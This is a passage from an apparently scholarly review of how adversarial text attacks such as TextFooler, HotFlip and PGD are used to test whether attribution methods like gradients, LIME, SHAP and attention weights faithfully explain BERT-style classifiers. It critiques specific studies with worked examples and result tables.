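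Random selection also found a smaller share of the altered words in heavily altered texts, probably because these texts tend to be longer and 20 words cover less of them. Twenty random words would include nearly half of the altered words in a 43-word news item, but only about 13% in a 152-word review.

This is among the more direct comparisons of gradient and attention scores on transformers, but it uses attention rollout, which is only one way to use attention, and Tuck and Verma's formula for it differs from Abnar and Zuidema's. Their formula multiplies the layers' attention matrices in the opposite order and adds up the attention from all positions, although a classifier usually bases its output on one position. If the code follows the formula, the comparison may be unfair to attention.

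A method could also find the altered words just because they are rare. Attacks often replace words with rarer ones, and some attack detectors work by looking for rare words. A score that was high for every rare word would do well on this test even if it had little to do with the prediction.

Tuck and Verma's detector also masks the top 20 words one at a time and measures how far the text's overall representation moves. They expected altered words to be unusually sensitive to masking. The average shift was 0.014 for ordinary texts and 0.028 for attacked ones. The ratio between the two was 1.93 when they chose the words by gradient ranking, 1.91 with attention rollout and 1.88 at random. Since the ratio barely changed with the choice of words, attacked texts seem to be less stable as a whole, and the averages do not show that altered words are unusually sensitive.

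The detector was still more accurate with the gradient ranking than with random words in all 18 combinations of dataset, model and attack. Some of this difference may come from the importance scores rather than from which words the detector masked, because it also received the scores as input, and the random version gave every chosen word a score of 1.

### Fidelity on attacked texts

Crothers and colleagues measured fidelity on texts from successful attacks. Fidelity is high when masking a few top-ranked words changes the label. They again ranked the words by integrated gradients. Besides TextFooler and DeepWordBug, they used a genetic attack, which alters random words and combines the most successful results, and HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose its changes. The table gives fidelity in per cent for two of their four datasets.

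| Texts | BERT: film reviews (SST-2) | BERT: climate tweets | RoBERTa: film reviews (SST-2) | RoBERTa: climate tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 49.1 | 67.8 | 45.5 | 72.2 |
| DeepWordBug | 69.0 | 81.8 | 68.0 | 55.2 |
| TextFooler | 87.9 | 80.6 | 77.4 | 73.1 |
| Genetic attack | 79.8 | 87.1 | 56.7 | 51.9 |
| HotFlip | 77.1 | 86.6 | 57.6 | 47.9 |

For BERT on SST-2, TextFooler raises fidelity from 49.1 to 87.9. On average, masking about 12% of the tokens changes the label of an attacked text, compared with about 51% for an ordinary text. Fidelity also rises for every attack on the two datasets not shown. Crothers and colleagues explain that attacks are designed to change as few words as possible, so the new label depends on a few altered tokens. The explanation ranks these tokens highly, and masking them often restores the original label.

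That is plausible, but there is another reason to expect the rise. TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes, which often leaves the text only just past the boundary between two labels, where almost any further disturbance could change the label back. Tuck and Verma's results with random masking are consistent with this. Crothers and colleagues did not measure fidelity with a random word ranking on the attacked texts, so it is unclear how much of the rise is due to the explanation finding the right words.

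RoBERTa on climate tweets is the exception. Three of the attacks lower its fidelity, from 72.2 to as low as 47.9, while TextFooler leaves it about the same. Crothers and colleagues suggest that this classifier already relied on a few strong words, and that the attacks disrupted these words, so the importance scores became more evenly spread over the remaining ones. They did not test this explanation, and it does not account for TextFooler's different effect.

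Crothers and colleagues also retrained the classifiers on a mixture of ordinary and attacked texts, because earlier work had suggested that such training makes models more interpretable. They found no consistent pattern across 32 retrained classifiers. For example, after BERT was retrained with DeepWordBug's texts, its fidelity rose from 10.3 to 80.5 on ordinary news-site comments but fell from 67.8 to 65.8 on ordinary climate tweets.

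### When the attack already used the score

Leave-one-out scores can't be validated by checking whether they give high ranks to the words that TextFooler changed. TextFooler works down that same ranking from the top, skipping mainly stop words and words without an acceptable synonym, so scores computed on the original texts will almost certainly pass whether or not they are faithful. If the scores were a poor guide to the classifier, TextFooler would have to go further down the list before the label changed, but the changed words would still come from the top.

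Jin and colleagues' comparison with random words is not circular, because it tests whether the ranking makes the attack more effective and could have shown that it does not. Treating the attack's choice of words as independent evidence of what the classifier relied on is circular.

The problem also affects Tuck and Verma's results, though less so, because they did not test removal scores and they computed their rankings on the attacked texts. But Chen and Liu note that TextFooler and DeepWordBug rank words by deleting them, and BERT-Attack by replacing them with an unknown token. The positions altered by all three attacks therefore tended to have high removal scores before the attack, which gives an advantage to any method that tends to agree with removal scores. In Jain and Wallace's recurrent classifiers, gradient scores agreed with removal scores more than attention weights did, so some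 of the gradient ranking's lead may come from how the attacks select words.

Attacks that choose words in other ways avoid this. The genetic attack picks words at random, and BERT's fidelity on SST-2 still rose to 79.8 under it, so that rise does not depend on a removal ranking. HotFlip is less independent because it uses gradients, as does Crothers and colleagues' explanation.

One could also remove needless changes from the answer key, the list of altered words, by putting back each original word in turn and keeping only the replacements that, when undone, restore the original label. In "a terrific flick", changed from "a great film", putting back "film" restores "positive" but putting back "great" does not, so only "flick" stays. But this procedure scores each word by swapping it for another and checking how the output changes, so it is also a removal score, with the original word as the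 filler.

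## Whether an explanation changes when an attack flips the prediction

Tuck and Verma explained only the attacked text and looked for the altered words in its explanation. Manna and Sett explain each text before and after a successful attack and measure how much the scores change. They presented this test, adversarial sensitivity, at the BlackboxNLP workshop in November 2024 as an alternative to removal tests.

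### The premise and the attacks

The test assumes that if a model gives two similar texts different labels, its reasoning about them must have differed. An explanation method that gives both texts nearly the same scores therefore fails. Manna and Sett call passing the test necessary but not sufficient for a method to be faithful.

For this premise they cite Jacovi and Goldberg, who found assumptions of this kind in the literature but did not show that they are true. The premise is safe to assume if it only means that some number inside the model changed. But the test requires a change large enough to reorder the words by importance, which is a much stronger claim.

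Manna and Sett attack each classifier in three ways and never alter stop words:

- **Words.** This attack follows TextFooler but accepts replacements with a similarity of 0.5 to the original word, where the usual limit is 0.7. Some replacements are therefore looser than near-synonyms.
- **Characters.** This attack ranks words by replacing each with an unknown token, then misspells the top ones, within limits on the number of edits and on the change to the whole sentence.
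- **Names and numbers.** This attack swaps names, places, numbers and similar details, which should make no difference to the label. It makes only one round of changes.

They keep an attacked text only if the classifier gives the new label a probability of at least 70%. This threshold removes flips that barely crossed the decision boundary. It is also meant to remove out-of-distribution inputs, because models are often less confident about them. But high confidence is only weak evidence that an input is in-distribution. Feng and colleagues found that a question-answering model could stay confident even after they cut the question to a single word.

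### Measuring the distance

The distance between the two explanations is

d = 1 − (τ + 1)/2

where τ is a rank correlation. If both explanations put the words in the same order, d is 0, and if the order reverses completely, d is 1. Without ties, d is simply the share of word pairs that change order.

Ordinary rank correlations need both lists to contain the same items, but an attack can change which tokens are in the list. BERT splits unfamiliar words into pieces, so one misspelt word may become three tokens. Manna and Sett considered rank-biased overlap, which accepts unequal lists, but rejected it because the user has to choose how much the top of the list should count.

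They use a version of Kendall's τ from Yoo, Escobedo and Skolfield (2018), in *A New Correlation Coefficient for Comparing and Aggregating Non-strict and Incomplete Rankings*. It drops every item that is missing from either ranking and computes

τ = Σ aᵢⱼbᵢⱼ / (m(m − 1))

Here m is the number of items that appear in both rankings, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items. The value aᵢⱼ is 1 if the first ranking puts item i ahead of item j or level with it, and −1 if it puts i behind j. The value bᵢⱼ is the same for the second ranking. Dividing by m(m − 1) matters when the rankings are incomplete. If two judges rank only the same two of three candidates, in opposite orders, an older coefficient gives −1/3, while this one gives −1, the value for complete disagreement.

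The coefficient comes from research on group decisions, where it is fair to ignore candidates on whom a judge has no opinion. In an attacked text, though, the missing word is the one that the attack replaced. Suppose "a great film" becomes "a terrific film". If the comparison matches tokens by word, it drops both "great" and "terrific", and the distance depends only on how the explanations rank "a" and "film". If it matches tokens by position, a misspelling that splits into three tokens shifts every later token, and the distance compares scores for unrelated words. Manna and Sett do not specify which rule they used.

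### Results for six methods

They tested six explanation methods on BERT and DistilBERT, using film-review sentences (SST-2), news topics (AG News) and tweets that may contain hate speech. Two, LIME and SHAP, work by removing words. The other four are gradients and integrated gradients, each with and without multiplying the result by the token's numerical representation. They did not test attention weights.

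The table gives the results for BERT on SST-2. The last three columns are removal measures, and the final one is the rank correlation with leave-one-out scores. Lower sufficiency scores are better.

| Method | d: words | d: characters | d: names and numbers | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Match with leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
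| SHAP | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Gradient | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Gradient × input | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Integrated gradients × input | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Manna and Sett conclude that the plain gradient and integrated gradients are not sensitive enough, while the other four methods do better. The pattern was similar for DistilBERT and for the tweets. On AG News, every method except the plain gradient had lower distances than on the other datasets.

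The plain gradient comes last on this test but does moderately well on the removal measures, where gradient × input does worse. Manna and Sett see such disagreements as a reason to adopt their test, because they think removal tests rely on false assumptions. But the two overall rankings for BERT on SST-2 differ on only 4 of the 15 pairs of methods. Two of these pairs involve integrated gradients × input, which beats LIME by 0.02 and SHAP by 0.05 under the word attack. Manna and Sett report no margins of error, so these gaps may be due to chance. The other two pairs involve the plain gradient, which ranks below integrated gradients and gradient × input only on adversarial sensitivity.

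Earlier work also found that rankings depend on the kind of test. In *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, Yin, Shi and colleagues (2022) proposed two criteria to complement removal tests and found that conclusions about faithfulness could vary substantially between them.

Some of the distances are also based on little data, because the third attack rarely succeeded. BERT's accuracy on SST-2 is 92.4% before the attack and 99.4% after it, which makes sense only if the second figure covers different texts, presumably those BERT classified correctly before the attack. If so, the attack flipped about 6 of every 1,000 texts, and the confidence filter may have removed some of these. Manna and Sett do not report how many pairs remained. On the tweets, which have two possible labels, BERT was right only 54.3% of the time. Results for a classifier this close to guessing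 may not carry over to a better one, although an explanation can be faithful to a poor classifier.

### What random scores would get

On average, two unrelated rankings put half of all word pairs in the same order, so their distance is about 0.5. A program that assigned random numbers to words without using the model would therefore score about 0.5 on this test.

Manna and Sett do not include a random baseline in their main results or appendix. They report 18 distances for each method, covering both models, three datasets and three attacks. These run from 0.04 to 0.34 for the plain gradient and from 0.50 to 0.58 for integrated gradients. If a higher distance counts in a method's favour, random numbers would score better than the plain gradient in every case and only slightly worse than integrated gradients.

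The high values also look odd against the baseline, because an attack that thoroughly scrambled LIME's ranking would give a distance of about 0.5. A distance of 0.74 means that 74% of the word pairs changed order, so the second ranking is closer to the reverse of the first than to an unrelated ranking. With the third attack, where perhaps only a name has changed, the figure is 86%. Something must be systematically reversing the rankings to produce distances this far above 0.5.

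### Two exact explanations, two opposite results

This could happen in a linear classifier, which adds up a fixed contribution from each word, as in the "flick" example. Three words contribute +2.0, −1.7 and −0.2, a total of +0.1, so the label is "positive". An attack then replaces the first word with a synonym that contributes +1.8, which lowers the total to −0.1 and flips the label.

| Text and label explained | First word | Second word | Third word | Order, highest score first |
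|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, "positive" | +2.0 | −1.7 | −0.2 | First, third, second |
| Attacked, "positive" | +1.8 | −1.7 | −0.2 | First, third, second |
| Attacked, "negative" | −1.8 | +1.7 | +0.2 | Second, third, first |

If the explanation keeps scoring the words for "positive", their order stays the same and d is 0. If it scores them for whichever label the classifier predicts, every sign reverses, which reverses the order, and d is 1. The result is the same when the replaced word is left out, because the other two words keep their order in the first case and swap in the second.

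Both explanations are exact because their scores are the numbers that the classifier adds up, yet one gets the worst possible result on the test and the other gets the best. Passing the test is therefore not necessary for faithfulness, at least until someone specifies which label the scores should explain.

The confidence filter would reject this example. If the total is the logit for "positive" against "negative", a total of −0.1 gives the new label a probability of only 52%. Multiplying every contribution by ten leaves both rankings unchanged but makes the new total −1, which raises the probability to 73% and passes the filter.

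A method can do well on this test without describing the model at all, because the question changes with the predicted label. One could argue that this label is the natural one to explain, and someone who asks why a review was positive and then why its altered version was negative should get two very different lists. But a program could produce such lists while ignoring everything about the classifier except the label. Suppose it gives every word in the dictionary a fixed random number, uses these numbers as scores for "positive", and reverses their signs whenever the classifier predicts "negative". Every pair of unaltered words would change order when the label flips. Even if the altered words count too, a 20-word sentence with three altered words would have an average distance of about 0.9. No method in the experiment did that well against the word attack.

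A real network is more complex than this linear classifier, so an attack may change how it treats a whole sentence, for example by hiding a negation. Faithful scores should then change even for a fixed label. The linear case doesn't rule this out, but it shows that we can't tell from a high or low distance alone whether it happened.

### How much of the published ranking comes from signs

Manna and Sett computed the scores with a software library whose paper, *ferret* (2022), describes a score as a token's contribution to the prediction for a chosen target class. They do not report how they chose the class. The library's defaults do not show which class they used, because ferret uses class 1 when a user explains a single text but the predicted class when a user evaluates samples from a dataset. However, Manna and Sett define a score as a token's importance "for the prediction f(x)", which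 suggests the predicted class.

The distances also suggest that the label being explained switched with the prediction. If the label had stayed fixed, small edits should have left much of a signed ranking intact, and it is hard to see how LIME could get a distance of 0.86. Of the three attacks, the names-and-numbers attack gave LIME and SHAP their highest distances and the plain gradient its lowest, in all six combinations of model and dataset. If the distance measured how far the model's reasoning had changed, the methods' distances should rise and fall together. Switching the label explains the opposite movements, because then the less an edit disturbs the words' influence, the more completely the signed rankings reverse and the less an unsigned ranking changes.

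The plain gradient appears to be unsigned. Ferret's current code computes it with the Saliency function from the Captum library, which returns absolute values by default, though the version that Manna and Sett used in 2024 may have differed. An absolute value shows how strongly the output responds to a word but not in which direction. In the linear classifier, the unsigned scores would be 2.0, 1.7 and 0.2 before the attack and 1.8, 1.7 and 0.2 after it. The distance is 0 whichever label one explains.

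The effect of the label is easy to calculate for LIME, which in ferret explains the probability of the target class. With two labels, the probabilities add up to 1, so LIME's scores for "negative" are its scores for "positive" with the signs reversed, apart from random variation in the texts it samples. Reversing one of two rankings changes τ to −τ, and therefore d to 1 − d. If Manna and Sett explained the predicted label, LIME's distance of 0.74 would have been about 0.26 for a fixed label.

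The same conversion is only approximate for the other signed methods, some of which explain the logit instead of the probability. The table shows the results of this conversion for the word attack on BERT and SST-2.

| Method | Published distance | Estimated distance for a fixed label |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients × input | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| LIME | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| SHAP | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Gradient × input | 0.66 | 0.34 |
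| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Random scores (expected, not measured) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gradient | 0.17 | 0.17 |

On these estimates, no method beats random scores once the label is fixed, and the four best methods in the published ranking end up much closer to the gradient. Their order also changes, because the method whose scores reversed most completely also had the most stable scores with the label fixed. Integrated gradients × input may have ranked first because the attack hardly changed its scores for a fixed label, which is the property the test was supposed to penalise.

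The AG News results also fit this account. AG News has four labels, so a switch from one to another does not reverse every score. A word like "shares" could count against both sport and world news. The signed rankings should therefore reverse less completely than on SST-2. For BERT under the word attack, LIME's distance is 0.64 on AG News and 0.74 on SST-2, and SHAP's is 0.62 and 0.71. The gradient's distance is slightly higher on AG News, at 0.23 against 0.17. Manna and Sett note the drop on AG News but do not explain it.

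Plain integrated gradients are the exception, because they keep their signs and still stay around 0.5. A possible reason is that ferret's code adds up the gradients for all the numbers in each token's representation without first multiplying them by the input. That sum measures how the output responds if all these numbers rise by the same amount. But BERT subtracts the representation's average early on, which cancels any such rise. The sum should therefore be zero for every token apart from rounding errors, which would make the ranking of tokens random.

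The removal measures support this. For both models and all three datasets, the correlation between integrated gradients and leave-one-out scores lies between −0.04 and 0.00. The usual definition of integrated gradients includes multiplication by the input, so the "× input" row is the fairer test of the method. If this reading of the code is right, the poor result for plain integrated gradients comes from how the library adds up the numbers and should not count against the method.

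Signs don't show whether the gaps among the four leading methods are real, or whether the gradient's small changes are the right size. Tuck and Verma's results give some reason not to dismiss the gradient. Of the rankings they tested, it was the best at finding the words an attack had altered, but they did not test LIME or SHAP.

The way the attacks choose words is less likely to account for how the methods rank. Manna and Sett avoided attacks that use gradients because these might bias the comparison, but their word and character attacks choose words by removal scores, which could favor LIME and SHAP because they are also removal methods. Even so, integrated gradients × input does as well as LIME and SHAP on SST-2. The two methods that come last under the word and character attacks also come last under the names-and-numbers attack, which doesn't need to rank words.

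### What the test would do to attention weights

Attention weights are never negative and don't depend on which label is being explained, so on this test they would probably behave more like the plain gradient than like LIME.

The linear example can be rewritten for a classifier with one attention layer. Let the weights of the three positions be 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and let their representations be worth +4.0, −4.25 and −2.0 to the label "positive". The contributions are

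0.5 × 4.0 = 2.0, 0.4 × (−4.25) = −1.7 and 0.1 × (−2.0) = −0.2

If the attack changes the first representation to 3.6 and leaves the weights unchanged, the first contribution falls to 1.8 and the label flips. The attention heat map shows only the weights, so it does not change and d is 0. Yet in this example the weights correctly rank the positions by the size of their contributions both before and after the attack.

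A low distance would therefore be poor evidence against attention weights. Weights that shifted at random would score about 0.5, higher than the gradient, so a high distance would not be good evidence for attention weights either. In real attacks, the mixing of words in earlier layers may also change the weights, so the actual distance is hard to predict.

The test would also be a misleading way to compare different uses of attention. Hao and colleagues' gradient-based scores have signs and depend on the output chosen. With two labels, they could easily look far more sensitive than raw weights or attention rollout, even if all three ranked the words equally well by size. Such a result would show only that the gradient-based scores have a direction and the others do not, which is already clear from the formulas.

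### Controls that would make the test informative

The simplest control is to compute word scores for both labels on both texts. Comparing the two texts for a fixed label shows whether the words' influence changed. Comparing the two labels on the original text, which requires no attack, shows how much of the distance comes from switching the label being explained. In the linear classifier, the first comparison gives 0 and the second gives 1, so the label switch accounts for all of the distance when it is measured in the published way. Researchers could also repeat the comparison using absolute values for every method, so that LIME and the plain gradient are compared on the same basis.

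A test also needs baselines that are known to be unfaithful. DeYoung and colleagues included one such baseline, random scores, in their removal tests. The program that gives each word a permanent random number is a stricter baseline, because it reveals when a method can score well on a test merely by reversing its signs. If a method does not beat both baselines, the test gives no evidence that the method's sensitivity depends on the model.

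Edits that do not flip the label would show whether the flip matters. TextFooler tries many replacements that leave the label as it was, so the attack produces most of the material anyway. A researcher could pair each successful edit with one that changes the same positions by about as much but keeps the label, and subtract one distance from the other:

effect of the flip = d(edits that flip) − d(matched edits that do not)

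If a method's fixed-label distance is 0.26 for edits that flip the prediction and 0.25 for edits that don't, its scores are responding to edits in general, not to the flip. The two edits being compared should also change the logit by the same amount. For example, an edit that lowers it from 1 to −1 flips the label, and can be compared with one that lowers it from 3 to 1, which doesn't. Without this match, the flipping edits would tend to change the logit more, and the scores might change more for that reason alone.

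Even with these controls, researchers would need to know what a correct explanation should score. For a linear classifier, the flip should have about zero effect, so a positive effect can't be a general requirement. Ranking the words by score is also a poor summary for this classifier. With the label fixed, the first contribution and the total both fall by 0.2, so the scores capture the attack exactly, but a rank correlation discards the sizes of these changes. Comparing the sizes would keep that information and test agreement as Madsen and colleagues define it.

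Planted shortcuts could provide cases where the ranking should change. In one of Bastings and colleagues' designs, an invented token decides the label only if another specific token is also present. Replacing that other token makes the classifier fall back on the ordinary words of the review, so the invented token should no longer rank first. A useful version of the test would measure a large change in this case and almost none for the linear classifier, even if the label flips in both.

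## Attacks confined to the words an explanation selects

Manna and Sett let an attack choose which words to change and then compared the explanations of the original and altered texts. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, used the explanation to decide which parts of the input the attack may change. If an explanation has picked out the words or pixels that matter, a small change to them should flip the prediction, while flipping it by changing only the rest of the input should take a large change.

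Confining an attack to the features an explanation selects is meant to avoid a bias in removal tests. Researchers usually remove part of an image by overwriting it with a fixed colour, often black. Overwriting a black pixel with black changes nothing, so the pixel appears unimportant even if it belongs to the black dog that the classifier recognised. The test therefore favours bright pixels. Some explanation methods share this bias. Integrated gradients, for example, multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel's value and the reference colour, so with a black reference every black pixel scores zero.

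### The smallest change that flips the prediction

For a set S of features, Hsieh and colleagues define

Robustness-S = smallest ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and δᵢ = 0 for every i outside S

Here x is the input, f(x) is the predicted label, δ is the change, and ‖δ‖ is its length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). They compute Robustness-S twice for each explanation, once with S containing the selected features, when it should be low, and once with S containing all the others, when it should be high.

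Suppose an explanation of "This movie is great. I love it." selects "great" and "love". If a change of length 0.5 to these two words flips the prediction, while the other five words need a change of length 3, the explanation does well on both criteria. Hsieh and colleagues repeat the measurement for the top 5%, 10% and so on up to 45% of the features and report the area under the resulting curve, so that the result doesn't depend on one cut-off.

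Nobody can compute these values exactly for a network of realistic size, because the problem is NP-hard and every known exact method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Hsieh and colleagues therefore use projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small steps in the direction that most weakens the current label. After each step, they undo any change outside S. They repeat the attack with different limits on the size of the change to find the smallest limit at which it succeeds.

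A successful attack of length 0.8 proves that Robustness-S is at most 0.8. The true value may be lower, because a search that finds no shorter attack may have missed one. So if two explanations get 0.8 and 0.7, their true values could be in the opposite order. Verification methods give a lower bound by proving that no change below a certain size can flip the prediction. Hsieh and colleagues decided against these methods because they were slow and often gave bounds that were far too low.

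### Searching for the best set

Hsieh and colleagues also built explanations that optimise these criteria. Their simplest method, Greedy, starts with an empty set and keeps adding the feature that improves the result most. Greedy misses features that matter only in combination. If an attack must change two pixels together, adding either one alone appears useless.

Their main method, Greedy-AS, tries each feature in many combinations:

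1. Add a random group of the remaining features to the set chosen so far, and run the attack to measure Robustness-S. Do this for 5,000 random groups.
2. Fit a formula that predicts the results by adding up one weight for each feature, much as LIME does.
3. Add the 5% of features with the best weights to the set, and start again.

The combinations made a large difference on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The area for the selected features was 82.81 with Greedy-AS and 171.56 with Greedy, where lower is better. A single round of the regression already reached 83.59. Greedy-AS is slow, taking 136 seconds per ImageNet photograph, compared with 0.024 seconds for a gradient score.

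### Results for images and text

Greedy-AS had the best average on both criteria for digits, photographs and text, as expected, since it optimises those criteria. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) argues that this biases the comparison in favour of Greedy-AS. The results for the other methods are more informative. On ImageNet, the plain gradient had an area of 45.53 for the selected features, not significantly different from the 43.97 of Greedy-AS. Leave-one-out (58.46) and SHAP (60.02) did worse than a random ranking (56.11).

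For text, Hsieh and colleagues used a recurrent network that sorts questions from Yahoo! Answers into ten topics with 71% accuracy. The deletion columns show the results of an ordinary removal test with two fillers, and the last column comes from a user study.

| Method | Attack on selected words (lower is better) | Attack on other words (higher is better) | Deletion, random filler (lower is better) | Deletion, zero filler (lower is better) | Match with people's keywords (higher is better) |
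|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 2.41 | 2.13 | 1.56 | 4.60 | 0.76 |
| Gradient | 2.91 | 1.97 | 2.57 | 5.28 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.14 | 1.86 | 2.96 | 5.64 | 0.61 |
| SHAP | 3.34 | 1.81 | 2.23 | 1.52 | 0.64 |
| Leave-one-out | 4.04 | 1.74 | 2.07 | 3.81 | 0.56 |
| Random | 7.64 | 1.71 | 2.63 | 6.30 | 0.25 |

Greedy-AS scores best on the deletion test when deleted words are replaced with random word vectors, but SHAP scores best by a wide margin when they are replaced with zeros. SHAP also uses zeros as its filler here, so the result is another example of the match between method and filler that Ju and colleagues found. It supports Hsieh and colleagues' criticism of removal tests.

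In the user study, 30 people with a computer science background read sentences with their correct topics and marked the five to seven most relevant words. Each of the 30 sentences got ten sets of marks. Greedy-AS matched the most frequently marked words best overall, with a mean average precision of 0.76. Its top word was right for 83% of the sentences, behind a method called Anchor (93%) and a variant of integrated gradients (90%).

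Hsieh and colleagues count this as extra evidence that Greedy-AS finds the features responsible for the prediction, if people can pick out those features, but the study doesn't show that they can. The participants learned nothing about the network and marked words that fit the correct topic, so the study measures plausibility.

### Changing a vector instead of a word

Hsieh and colleagues attack text by changing the numbers in the vector that represents a word, while a word-substitution attack replaces the whole vector with another word's. Their method allows changes of any size and tests every word in the same way, whether or not it has a near-synonym. It also leaves the rest of the sentence in place.

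The drawback is that the new vector almost never belongs to a word, so there is no altered sentence for a person to read and check whether the meaning was preserved. If the nearest word to "great" is at a distance of 4 and the attack succeeds at 0.5, the network has a weakness at a point that no text corresponds to. The new vector is also an out-of-distribution input, though a less drastic one than a sentence with half its words missing. Distances also depend on each network's own vectors, so they are not comparable between networks.

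Yin and colleagues applied the same criterion to BERT and a bidirectional LSTM, using PGD on the vectors of the selected words. They also introduced VaPGD, which attacks all the words at once within a small fixed limit and scores each word by how far its vector moved. The table shows their results on film-review sentences (SST-2), with comprehensiveness for comparison.

| Method | BERT: comprehensiveness (higher is better) | BERT: smallest change (lower is better) | LSTM: comprehensiveness (higher is better) | LSTM: smallest change (lower is better) |
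|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.562 | 0.626 | 0.609 | 4.367 |
| Removal score | 0.498 | 0.655 | 0.595 | 4.436 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.420 | 0.711 | 0.606 | 4.500 |
| Gradient × input | 0.257 | 0.814 | 0.520 | 4.327 |
| Gradient | 0.371 | 0.546 | 0.196 | 3.448 |
| VaPGD | 0.373 | 0.542 | 0.229 | 3.420 |
| Random | 0.202 | 0.853 | 0.162 | 5.394 |

VaPGD barely improves on the plain gradient, which is unsurprising because the two scores are the same when the attack takes only one step. For the LSTM, the gradient is close to the best method when an attack changes the selected words but close to random when the test removes them. Yin and colleagues advise choosing a method by the kind of faithfulness one needs.

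### Easy to exploit, but not used

A word can be easy to exploit without having supported the original prediction. "Film" was one such word, because an attack could change it to "flick". Yin and colleagues describe a text that BERT labels positive although it contains "hate". Removing "hate" hardly affects the prediction, because the word counts against a positive label. But pushing its vector towards something even more negative may flip the label, so their criterion rewards explanations that rank "hate" highly.

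For a linear classifier, one can calculate exactly what Robustness-S rewards. Let the total be z = Σ wᵢxᵢ, with the label "positive" if z is above zero. For a change of a given length, the total moves furthest if each feature in S moves in proportion to its weight wᵢ. The length needed to reach the boundary is then

Robustness-S = |z| / √(Σ wᵢ² over the features in S)

If two features have weights of 2 and 10 and values of 3 and 0, their weighted sum is 6, all of it from the first feature. To flip the label, an attack must change the first feature by 3 or the second by only 0.6. Robustness-S therefore ranks the second feature higher, even though it contributed nothing to the sum.

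The formula contains the weights, but the features' values enter it only through the total, which is the same for every S. In a linear classifier the weights are the gradients, so ranking features by the size of the gradient is always optimal. The calculation implies that the plain gradient would do well simply because the test measures nearly the same thing, which probably explains much of its success. Hsieh and colleagues suggest instead that the gradient does well because it needs no reference value.

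Hsieh and colleagues would not accept that the feature with the value 0 is unimportant, because they want explanations to include absences. A handwritten 7 is a 7 partly because the space to its left is blank, and filling in that space could turn it into a 9. An explanation of why the classifier chose 7 over 9 should therefore include the blank space, but replacing pixels with black can never reveal its importance, because it is already black. This is a good argument for digits, where blank space has a definite meaning. It is weaker for word vectors, where zero does not mean that anything is absent, and it does not help with "hate", which is present and counts against the label.

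The same difficulty arises when Hsieh and colleagues compare their method, Greedy-AS, with SHAP. On ImageNet, SHAP scored 143 in a deletion test and Greedy-AS scored 220, where lower is better. Hsieh and colleagues suspect that SHAP had found adversarial artifacts, meaning features that are vulnerable without being meaningful. But Greedy-AS searches for vulnerable features by design, so the same suspicion applies to it. They reply that its selections look meaningful in their example images, which is again a judgement of plausibility.

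One experiment gives some independent support to scores of this kind. Yin and colleagues studied a parser, a program that works out grammatical structure, on 100 sentences similar to "I saw a cat with a telescope". The last noun settles whether "with" belongs to "saw" or to "cat", so they treat it as an approximate right answer. The gradient and VaPGD tended to rank this noun near the top. (The parser could also be relying on a habit, such as usually attaching "with" to the verb, and then the noun would be the wrong answer.)

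Low Robustness-S therefore shows that small changes to the selected words can change the prediction. Someone protecting a classifier needs to know this, but it does not show which words led to the prediction. *Rethinking Robustness* adds that any test based on attacks depends on how well the model resists them. If a classifier changes its label after tiny changes almost anywhere in the text, explanations may get similar scores even if some are much more faithful than others.

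### What the test would reward in attention weights

Neither Hsieh and colleagues nor Yin and colleagues tested attention weights, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied Robustness-S to them. Of the three closest recent papers, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) applies Robustness-S to image models. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) explains generative models, including Phi-3 medium, but adds random noise to the word vectors and measures how much the scores vary. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) includes attention-based scores but measures how far an attack can change the scores themselves.

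The linear formula gives an idea of what to expect. In a classifier with one attention layer, let the logit be z = Σ aᵢ(w · hᵢ), where aᵢ is the attention weight, hᵢ the representation at position i, and w the weights of the last layer. If an attack changes only hᵢ and the attention weights stay fixed,

Robustness-S for position i = |z| / (aᵢ‖w‖)

The position with the largest attention weight always needs the smallest change, so the heat map gets a perfect result whatever the representations contain. In the earlier example of a penalised classifier, the position with a weight of 0.01 contributed 0.5 and the one with a weight of 0.99 contributed only 0.099. If ‖w‖ is 1, an attack needs a change of about 60 at the first position and 0.6 at the second. The heat map would therefore pass the test even though it gives a weight of only 0.01 to the position that contributed most.

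This also fits Meister and colleagues' finding that attention weights agreed well with gradient scores for the representations but poorly with those for the words. An attack on the word vectors would pass through the layers that mix the words, so attention weights would not automatically have this advantage. In a real network, changing a representation also changes the attention weights, and the formula leaves out this effect.

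### Searching the whole space of changes

A test based on PGD can also go wrong because the attack misses an adversarial example. Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, avoid this with verification methods, which calculate limits on a network's outputs for every possible change up to a fixed size. Their method, EVA, first computes

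overlap = highest possible score of any other label − lowest possible score of the predicted label

using the guaranteed limits. An overlap of zero or less proves that no change of that size can flip the prediction. EVA then freezes one part of the image, computes the overlap again, and scores the part by how much the overlap falls.

Suppose that with everything free to change, the score for "dog" can't fall below 2 and the score for "cat" can't rise above 5, so the overlap is 3. With the dog's head frozen, "dog" can't fall below 4 and "cat" can't rise above 3, so the overlap is −1. The head's own score is the reduction in overlap, 3 − (−1) = 4. The network provably keeps its answer as long as the head doesn't change.

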